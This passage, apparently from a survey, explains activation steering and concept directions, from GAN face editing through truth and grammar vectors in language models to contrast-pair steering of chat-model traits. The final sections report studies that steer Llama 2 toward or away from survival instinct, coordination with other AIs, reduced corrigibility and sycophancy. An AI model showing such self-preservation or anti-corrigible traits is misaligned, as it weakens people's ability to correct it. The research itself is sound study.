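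A unit's activation can correlate with trees without causing them to appear, so the team also clamped units to fixed values. To remove an object, they set a group of units to zero. To insert one, they set the units to their average activations at places where the object normally appears. A person chose the object, and an automatic search found the group of 20 units with the largest effect on it.

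In church pictures, switching off more tree units removed more of the trees and left the buildings in place. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows were equally hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that bedrooms always have windows and conference rooms always have chairs. It's also possible that such objects depend on more than 20 units, since 65 units in one layer of the living room generator matched sofas. The edits also had side effects. In some scenes, a painting appeared where a window had been.

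For visual defects, a person chose the units by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. Finding 20 defect-causing units this way took about ten minutes. The team then set those units to zero in 10,000 images that strongly activated them. This lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Setting 20 random units to zero left it at 43.17. Raters found the edited image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for random units. Few hand-designed edits have such clear evidence, but the gain would be smaller across all images because most don't activate these units so strongly.

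Inserting objects worked only in some places. Switching on 20 door units at one spot on a building often produced a door whose size and style matched the building. The same edit in the sky or on a tree produced no door. It also had a weaker effect on later layers there, so those layers seem to suppress doors in implausible places. This keeps the pictures realistic but prevents users from adding a door wherever they want.

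### Moving a face across a classifier's boundary

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used probe vectors instead. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses with an image classifier. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on most of the latent codes from the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. The unit vector n is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, and the edit adds αn to the latent code z, the generator's input. The edit changed all five attributes, but faces moved more than about 5 units from the boundary no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random latent codes lie that far from the boundary.

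Making a face older also tended to make it male or add glasses. The cosine between the age and glasses directions was 0.38, and between age and gender it was 0.49. Across the generated faces, the scores for the same attributes had correlations of 0.35 and 0.42. The two sets of numbers should be close, because the latent codes come from a standard normal distribution, for which

correlation(n₁ · z, n₂ · z) = n₁ · n₂

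Because this distribution has equal variance in every direction, using a mean difference instead of a probe vector would have changed little here. The entanglement comes from the training photographs, where older men wear glasses more often.

To reduce it, Shen and colleagues subtracted the part of one direction that lies along the other:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

The age and glasses directions have a cosine of 0.38, so one step along the age direction also moves the code 0.38 towards glasses. A step along n₁′ moves it 0 towards glasses and 0.86 towards old age, and a slightly larger coefficient makes up for the reduced ageing. In the examples shown, faces grow older without becoming male, and gain glasses without ageing.

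*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, measured the side effects of edits made without the projection by rescoring 2,000 faces after each edit. Moving faces towards old age raised the age score by 0.50 and the score for being male by 0.35, but the glasses score by only 0.08. Moving them towards glasses, however, raised the age score a lot. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

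They also used a face recognition network to measure changes in identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The age edit changed identity by 0.53. In StyleGAN, a later design whose first layers turn z into an intermediate vector w, they could edit w instead. This raised the age score slightly more, by 0.54, but changed identity by only 0.28. The two GANs were trained on different photographs, so the design may not explain the whole improvement. Some change in identity is unavoidable, since glasses make a person harder to recognise even in real photographs. Comparing real photographs of the same people with and without glasses would have shown how much change to expect.

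Projection didn't help when the team edited w. The age and glasses directions were already almost orthogonal, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet the age edit still added glasses. The variances in w needn't be equal, so the classifier's glasses direction may differ from the one that makes the generator draw glasses. A vector can then be orthogonal to the classifier's direction and still add glasses.

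### One StyleGAN2 channel at a time

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, returned to single channels. StyleGAN2 uses w to compute a "style" number for each channel, and this number scales the channel across the whole image. Of the network's 9,088 style numbers, 6,048 act on the channels that form the picture's content, and the others affect only colour.

To find the channel for an attribute, the team collected example faces that have it and measured how far each style number was from its average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. They ranked channel u by

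θᵤ = |mᵤ| / sᵤ

where mᵤ is the mean of these deviations over the examples and sᵤ is their spread. A high score means that the examples deviate consistently in the same direction. A person then checks the highest-ranked channels by changing them and looking at the pictures. The method starts like a mean difference, but it uses the difference only to choose a coordinate and leaves all other coordinates unchanged.

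Finding a channel that controls an attribute usually takes only 10 to 30 examples of the attribute, compared with the 20,000 faces that Shen and colleagues selected for each classifier boundary. In a test on sideburns, smiles and grey hair with 20 examples each, the search covered only channels active in the relevant part of the face, and a correct channel was among the top five more than 92% of the time.

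With 1,000 examples per attribute, the team found at least one clean channel for 16 of 26 attributes. They found none for "young", although wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had one. Editing age therefore requires changing several channels and deciding whether to include glasses.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a measure of side effects called attribute dependency. It uses classifiers for many attributes and calculates

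AD = average over images of (1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σᵢ

where Δlᵢ is the change in the raw score for attribute i, σᵢ is that score's standard deviation over many generated images, and k is the number of attributes other than the target. Before comparing methods, the team adjusted the strength of each edit, image by image, until the target attribute's score had changed by the same amount. A weak edit therefore couldn't look precise merely because it did little.

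"StyleSpace Analysis" tested edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick on 3,000 images. At every edit strength, single channels changed other attributes less (lower "attribute dependency") than the classifier directions from InterFaceGAN, and they changed identity less. They also did better than GANSpace, which finds directions of high variance for a person to label. In the examples, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and its lipstick edit sometimes produced a different-looking person.

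This doesn't show that single channels are generally better than classifier vectors. All three attributes are among the 16 with a clean channel, so the test leaves out the cases where the method fails. The methods also edited different parts of the network, w for InterFaceGAN and the style numbers for the new method. On a separate measure of how far each number controls only one attribute, the style numbers scored 0.75 out of 1 and w scored 0.54. Training a classifier on the style numbers would have shown how much of the advantage came from editing them instead of w.

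Classifier mistakes also affect attribute dependency. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man's face that it would detect on a woman's. They used changes in the score to reduce this problem, but the measure still can't detect changes that no classifier covers, such as a different background.

### Vectors from pairs of prompts

Paired inputs for diffusion models are easy to create because a person can change one word of a text prompt and keep the rest. *EquiSteer* (2026) combines nine matched pairs of phrases, such as "a man" and "a woman", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach", to get 126 pairs for one steering vector. *SHIFT* (2026) uses pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and computes separate vectors for the text encoder and for layers inside the image network.

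Pairs of images are harder to make. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses AI image editors to change one picture towards each of two opposites. The default editor often got size, depth and spatial changes wrong, so the researchers had to use other editors.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) applies probe vectors to image generators, training a logistic probe for each layer and denoising step. It trains the probes on standardized activations but then divides each weight by the corresponding activation's original scale, which brings back the scaling problem that Pahde and colleagues demonstrated in classifiers.

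Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, tested a mean difference in the text encoder's output. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". For each prompt, the method averages the encoder's vectors over only the words that name the attribute. It then takes the mean difference between the two sets of prompts and scales it to a vector d of length 1. To edit a new image, a language model selects a few tokens of the prompt, such as "man" for a smile, and the method adds αd to them.

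The prompt pairs have to be balanced. When the prompts contrasted young women with old men, the age vector also changed gender, as InterFaceGAN's age direction had. Writing better prompts fixes this and is much easier than changing the photographs that a GAN learned from.

### Measuring strength and preservation

Ekin and Gandelsman measured the strength of an edit by how much it raised a visual question-answering model's score for the intended attribute (ΔVQA). They measured preservation with DreamSim, a network trained to estimate how different two images look, where a lower distance means that more of the original remains. Their 198 prompts covered local edits such as smiles, global ones such as winter, and changes of style. These are the results on the image model FLUX.dev:

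| Edit | Strength (ΔVQA) | Distance from original (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt difference, selected tokens | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Prompt difference, all tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Prompt difference, first token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| SAE direction (SAEdit) | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Adding the vector to every token strengthened the edit slightly but changed the image much more. Choosing the right tokens was therefore important for precision, even with the same vector.

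The last row is *SAEdit*, a method by Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's output and compared prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" to find the features that increase most. Their edit raises only those features, at one chosen token. They argue that edits using plain differences between text embeddings change too many other things, and show examples in which such an edit alters unrelated parts of the scene or barely produces the intended change.

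The table doesn't settle this disagreement, because the prompt difference made stronger edits but also changed the images more. On local edits, the kind that Kamenetsky and colleagues mainly tested, the SAE direction scored 0.32 for strength at a distance of 0.09, and the prompt difference scored 0.43 at 0.16. Comparing the distances at equal strength, as Wu and colleagues did, would be fairer. Ekin and Gandelsman plot both measures over a range of strengths and judge their own method to have the best balance. But they had to use a language model to write most of the prompts for the SAE method, because its inventors had released only examples, so the results may understate how well that method works.

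DreamSim is also less specific than attribute dependency, because it counts every visible change, including the intended one. The prompt difference's distance of 0.32 on global edits is hard to interpret, because turning summer into winter should change most of the picture. A large distance is better evidence of a side effect when the edit is a smile.

The prompt-difference vectors transferred to other models with the same text encoder, and Ekin and Gandelsman show examples from a video generator. But an edit can't produce what the image model can't draw. Ekin and Gandelsman failed to steer from five fingers to six because the model drew five-fingered hands for both prompts.

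A vector can also affect prompts it wasn't meant to change. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, show a vector that puts a pear in the image whatever the prompt. They add a classifier that estimates from each activation whether steering is needed, and scale the edit by the classifier's output. In their example, the pear then appears only when the prompt is about fruit. Bareeva and colleagues' conditional projection similarly used a classifier to decide when to remove an artifact.

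### Two nearly orthogonal vectors for one smile

Ekin and Gandelsman measured the cosine similarity between their vectors and the SAE-derived ones for two edits, and found 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". FLUX's main text encoder outputs 4,096 numbers per token, and two random vectors with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the two methods' vectors are hardly more alike than random ones.

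They conclude that there are several valid ways to construct an effective steering vector. That would count against the idea that each concept has one true direction, which every good method should find. But the anime result is weak evidence, because the SAE method averaged only 0.06 for strength on style edits, so the comparison may be between a vector that works and one that barely does. The SAE method did much better on local edits, which include smiles, so most of the evidence comes from the cosine for smiles.

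The image network could use a single direction to detect a smile even if two orthogonal vectors were equally effective. Suppose this direction is r = (1, 0), and take v₁ = (1, 1) and v₂ = (1, −1). These vectors are orthogonal, but each raises the smile coordinate by one. They differ only in their effect on the second coordinate, which may cause different side effects or none.

Such differences can be much larger in thousands of dimensions. If two vectors each have a cosine of c with r and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about c². Two vectors with a cosine of 0.17 with r would then have a cosine of about 0.03 with each other, the value found for "smile". Each would still be about ten times as closely aligned with r as a typical random vector.

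The near-orthogonality is evidence against the stronger claim that any vector that produces a smile must be close to the network's own smile direction. A vector can steer well even when most of its length is unrelated to the concept, so successful steering is poor evidence of how the network represents that concept. StyleGAN's age direction was earlier evidence of this, since it added glasses despite being almost orthogonal to the glasses direction.

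The image network's later activations could help show whether it has one smile direction or several. If both vectors work through the same direction, the changes they cause should become more alike in later layers, and adding both should have about the same effect as doubling one, at least for small edits. If the changes stay dissimilar even though both vectors produce a smile, the network probably has more than one way to produce it.

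## Truth and grammar in language models: mean differences and probes

In image classifiers, the mean difference usually removed a shortcut better than the probe vector, but part of that evidence came from fine-tuning rather than steering. The comparison is more direct in language models, because researchers have built both vectors from the same labelled examples and used each to edit the same activations. The mean difference was better at changing whether a model treats a statement as true, while the probe vector was better for grammatical features such as singular and plural.

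### Truthful answers from selected attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each attention layer consists of parallel units called heads. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads in total, and each outputs 128 numbers per token. The team ran the model on questions followed by correct or incorrect answers and trained a logistic probe on each head's output. They edited only the heads whose probes were most accurate.

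The probes therefore chose where to edit. For the edit itself, the team compared several directions, adding to each chosen head

α σ u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the steering coefficient. One direction came from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs of opposite statements without labels.

| Direction | α | True × informative | True | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
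|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 | 0.27 |

The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't score well by declining to answer. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and KL divergence measures how much the edit changes its next-token probabilities.

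Steering with the mean difference raised the main score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights, but it also disturbed the model more. It raised cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.41, which increased perplexity by about 28%, compared with 5% for the probe. For small edits, the gain should grow in proportion to the coefficient and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Weakening the mean difference edit until its KL divergence fell from 0.27 to the probe's 0.06 would then reduce its gain to 11.8 × √(0.06/0.27), or about 5.6 points. This estimate is rough because the edits aren't small, but it suggests that much of the mean difference's lead came from using a stronger edit.

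Equal coefficients don't give equal lengths here either. A probe gives more weight to directions along which activations vary little within each class, so its σ is smaller. In the earlier two-coordinate example, σ is 0.47 along the probe vector and 1 along the mean difference.

The edit transferred modestly to three other question sets. With the direction from TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

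### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used true and false versions of simpler statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y". To find where LLaMA-2 models represent truth, they swapped activations between prompts that differed in one city. Swapping middle-layer activations at the end of the statement and its full stop changed the model's true-or-false output, so they made their edits there.

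They then gave the model a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word and asked whether it was true or false. The vectors came from other data, such as the statements about cities, so this was a test of transfer. To measure an edit's effect on false statements, they calculated

NIE = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where each D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). D_false and D_true are for unedited false and true statements, and D_edited is for false statements after the edit. If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an edit that raises the false ones to 0.3 has a normalized indirect effect (NIE) of 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. These are the results for making false statements look true:

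| Training data | 13B, probe | 13B, mean difference | 70B, probe | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Mean-difference and probe vectors classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean difference had a much larger effect in the 13B model. The gap was smaller in the 70B model, where both kinds of vector, when derived from true and false statements, had effects near 1 in making true statements look false.

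Classification accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing training data. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it cut the mean difference's effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

Part of the probe's disadvantage may come from the vectors' lengths. Each vector was scaled so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe. This makes the probe vector equal to the projection of the mean difference d onto the probe's direction, so its length is c times that of d, where c is the cosine between the two. If the network reads truth along d, the probe vector's effect would be c² times that of the mean difference. A cosine of 0.41 would then explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.77, and a longer probe vector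 might have done much better.

The vectors in the last row of the table came from contrasting likely final words with unlikely ones in text that was neither true nor false. The mean difference still had an effect of about 0.7. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so the test can barely distinguish a truth vector from a likelihood vector. The correlation was −0.89 for the negated statements, because a model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Repeating the edits on negated statements would show which property each vector changes.

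Language models may represent truth along a direction because telling true statements from false ones helps them predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this helps if true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Their one-layer toy model first memorised facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

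### What the worst-case theorem guarantees

In 2023, Belrose, of EleutherAI, gave a theoretical argument for the mean difference. Suppose the network reads the property through an unknown linear score β · a + b. The labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different property from the one the network uses. The theorem assumes only that this score predicts the labels better than a constant guess, as measured by an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy.

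We first show that β · d must be positive. If it weren't, the average score on positive examples would be no higher than on negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average can't increase the average loss. The two class averages are equal or in the wrong order, so replacing both with the overall average can't increase it either. The score is now constant, so the original score was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

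Adding a small amount of a vector u changes the score in proportion to β · u. This change is positive for every permitted β if u points along the mean difference d. If u has any component perpendicular to d, some permitted β has a large enough opposing component to make the change negative. The mean difference is therefore the only direction guaranteed to increase every permitted score.

In the two-coordinate example, d is (1, 0) and the probe vector at length 1 is about (0.78, −0.62). If the network reads along (1, 5), adding d raises the score by 1, but adding the probe vector lowers it by about 2.3. If the network reads along the probe's direction, adding the probe vector raises the score more than adding d does.

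The choice therefore depends on how concerned one is that the network reads the property along an unusual direction. A network that read along (1, 5) would be using the property badly, and training should discourage that. The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change, not its size, because a permitted score can depend arbitrarily weakly on the activations.

The theorem does not rule out side effects, and it even implies some. If the network has a linear score for formality that predicts the truth labels better than chance, that score also meets the theorem's assumption, so adding the mean difference must also make the model treat the text as more formal.

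In a follow-up, EleutherAI extended the result from adding a concept to erasing it. If a share p of the examples has the property, the edit subtracts (1 − p)d from each of those and adds pd to each of the others, where d is the mean difference. This makes the class averages equal, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. Unlike the projections in image classifiers, the edit leaves the variation within each class unchanged, but it requires knowing the label of every input.

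### Grammar in matched sentences

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven kinds of direction on 29 grammatical tasks. They tested Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each task uses pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, with 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

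Their edit copies one coordinate from the second sentence's activations to the first's:

a(x₁) → a(x₁) + [u · a(x₂) − u · a(x₁)] u

where u has length 1. The second sentence sets the size of the edit, so nobody has to choose a steering coefficient. A successful edit makes the model continue "The author near the senators" with "are". They scored it by the change in the log odds of the second sentence's continuation against the first's.

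One of the seven directions came from distributed alignment search (DAS). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes how DAS uses gradient descent to find parts of the activation space where swapping values between two inputs changes the answer as a simple causal model predicts. Unlike probes and mean differences, which use only activations and labels, DAS optimizes the edit for its effect on the output.

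A method with this much freedom might succeed even if the model has no such feature. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task in which they replaced "is" and "are" with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Direction | Effect (log odds) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
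| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe weights | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two-cluster split, no labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of highest variance | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but most of its advantage disappeared in the control task. In models with 160 million or more parameters, DAS was less selective than the probe. It also found directions that had an effect in a newly initialized model, before it had learned any grammar.

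The probe beat the mean difference on both measures in all nine models. In the largest model, the probe multiplied the odds of the new continuation by about 31, while the mean difference multiplied them by about 18. Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probe settings for most models, which favours the probe, but the probe also did better in the three smallest models, where they used only one setting.

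With enough data, an unpenalized probe should approach the linear discriminant, S⁻¹d. This direction barely beat random directions. Inverting a covariance matrix estimated from 400 examples amplifies noise, especially when each token has thousands of activations. The successful probe was probably closer to d, as penalized probes tend to be.

These results seem to contradict the ones on truth. Vector length can't explain the difference, because CausalGym's edit adds the projection of d onto u for an average pair, and Marks and Tegmark scaled their vectors the same way. Transfer is a likelier explanation, since Marks and Tegmark trained on one kind of statement and tested on another, while the sentences in each CausalGym task share a template. A probe that cancels noise specific to its training sentences should do well in CausalGym and worse on new kinds of sentences.

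The mean difference may also have worked less well because Arora and colleagues computed it from only the first sentence of each pair. Differences in the other words then average out only roughly, whereas they would have cancelled exactly within a matched pair. The probe used the same sentences, but it can learn to give less weight to noisy directions.

The best place for an edit also depends on the layer. In one task, the model has to choose between "any" and "some" depending on whether "no" appears earlier in the sentence. The information about "no" moves through several words before it reaches the end of the sentence, so an edit at one word can work in early layers and fail in later ones. DAS and the probes mostly identified the same places as important.

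### Can an optimized direction use a dormant pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that an optimized direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is the unused pathway because it would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

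The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two activations. Copying the coordinate along this direction from input 5 to input 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Changing the input to 5 would give the same output, but the edit does not change the third activation, which normally carries the signal. Instead, it uses the information in the first activation to change the second, which affects the output.

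They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find directions that encode which name comes first. One direction was in an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. Editing along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but swapping all of the layer's activations slightly increased that preference.

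This MLP layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed that disconnected part from the direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream was much more robust, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

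Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the direction that normally carries the signal is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and editing along that direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

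This example works only if the remaining vector is left shorter than 1. When the vector is scaled to length 1, as the editing formula requires, it raises the output to 5. But the suspect direction also passes the test, because the network has only one output and both directions therefore leave the same vector, a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The toy network is too small for this test to separate good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in this network, since describing the activations in rotated coordinates swaps the directions' roles.

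The reply's objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They note that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their original paper. They say that several parts of a network often share a signal, so three parts with such an effect could together change the answer.

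The reply also criticizes a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues optimized each direction for one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That criticism seems right, since a direction's success on the pair used to find it shows little, as with difference vectors. A later paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), questions another assumption behind these tests, that different variables occupy separate activations.

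Steering through a dormant pathway can still produce the intended output, but it may put the network in a state that no real input produces, which makes side effects hard to predict. A mean difference largely avoids this because it includes only directions in which the average activations differ. In the toy network, the difference between the activations for inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), so adding it leaves the dormant activation at zero. It also changes the disconnected first activation, but this has no effect.

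Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with the choice of attention heads in Inference-Time Intervention. Using Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, they confirmed that mean-difference edits worked much better at 16 heads chosen by probes than at 16 random heads. They then optimized the edits to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. With these optimized edits, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the output weights of all the attention layers.

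Editing a single head was sometimes enough to match that performance. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched it, and none of the five had an accurate probe. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited head normally represents truthfulness. The probe-chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The optimized edits also did far better than the original mean-difference edits, but the strength of the optimized edits varied with the input, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

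Ostermann and colleagues rate optimized steering above difference-based steering on generalization. But better results on new prompts wouldn't show that the edit uses the network's own representation, which the control task and the random heads give reason to doubt.

### Comparisons on newer models

All the steering scores discussed so far come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The newer evidence is less complete, and most of it covers only a few properties, except for AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. Akar says the best method is still unclear, because Im and Li report that mean differences work better than other ways of constructing steering vectors, while Pres and colleagues find them less effective than earlier work had suggested.

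*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine between the logistic probe and mean-difference vectors in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are 8 degrees apart, so at equal length they should usually have similar effects. At 0.80, the angle is 37 degrees, and the choice between them could matter. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in harder cases because it separates the classes better. But better separation didn't make probe vectors steer better in Marks and Tegmark's tests, so the Qwen honesty case needs a direct steering comparison.

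Two truth probes from the same network can also differ greatly in their effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares probe directions fitted to different sets of examples in Gemma and Qwen2.5-14B. Adding one of them shifted the models' answers, and in Gemma subtracting it shifted them the other way. The other direction had almost no effect, changing the measured rate by no more than 0.019 in Gemma and 0.041 in Qwen. The strongest edits in Gemma were large, at 1.37 times the length of a typical activation vector. The paper compares the directions at matched coefficients because the total effect levels off at high strengths, which hides the difference between them.

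A probe can be useful for deciding when or how strongly to steer even if it doesn't provide the best steering direction, and some newer methods use one this way. The 2026 study of compassion and honesty uses the probe's decision boundary to choose which tokens to edit. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers Llama models towards values such as fairness and tradition, and by default sets the strength for each input from a probe's confidence.

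## Behavioural traits in chat models: how reliable contrast-pair vectors are

Traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, are harder to label clearly than truth or grammatical number. Researchers usually steer such traits with difference vectors from pairs of texts that show the trait and its opposite. Most studies of traits therefore measure how reliably difference vectors work, without comparing them with probe vectors.

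### ActAdd: one pair of prompts

Turner and colleagues call the recipe behind their love-and-hate vector Activation Addition, or ActAdd:

1. Pad the shorter prompt until both prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations entering a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one set from the other, token by token.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer.

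The difference covers only as many tokens as the two prompts had, so the edit changes only a few positions in the user's prompt.

ActAdd is good at steering a model's topic. With a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it. The effect on toxicity was smaller. In OPT, an ActAdd vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. In the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

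### Contrastive Activation Addition: hundreds of answer pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. (Later papers often cite the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), which gives the first author a different surname.)

One of their questions tests corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. It tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no, so A is the corrigible answer. The recipe makes two texts from this question that are identical except for the last letter, A in one and B in the other, and records the activations at that letter.

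Suppose the layer has two activations, one that tracks the letter and one that tracks corrigibility. In a question where A is the corrigible answer, the text ending in A might give (1, 0.5) and the text ending in B (−1, −0.5). The difference is (2, 1), most of which comes from the letter. In a second question, B is the corrigible answer, so the difference is (−2, 1). The two differences average to (0, 1), which leaves only corrigibility. If A were the corrigible answer in three questions out of four, the average would be (1, 1), and the vector would push the model towards the letter A as strongly as towards corrigibility.

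To steer the model, Panickssery and colleagues add the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt. For example, if the averaged vector is (0, 1), adding it once changes an activation of (0.3, −0.4) to (0.3, 0.6).

They tested seven traits on 50 new questions each. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the trait, for all of them except refusal:

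| Trait | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Sycophancy is the exception, since adding its vector lowered the score slightly. A system prompt asking for the trait sometimes worked better than the vector. The prompt alone raised the preference for immediate reward to 0.81, and the prompt and vector together raised it to 0.94. The prompt had almost no effect on hallucination.

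The vectors also affected free-form answers, although they were derived from single answer letters. In the 7B model, adding the sycophancy vector raised GPT-4's average rating of sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.26. Fine-tuning the same model on the sycophantic multiple-choice answers lowered the rating to zero, so the vector transferred to free-form answers better than the fine-tuning did. Subtracting a vector did not always lower the rating for its trait. For coordination with other AIs, subtraction raised the rating from 0.26 to 0.58.

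### Questions on which the vector backfires

An average over 50 questions can hide large differences between them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the same recipe to 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona or opinions, and measured the vector's effect on each question separately. They added the vector with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. Each time, they took the model's raw score for the answer showing the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven differences. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the trait instead of towards it.

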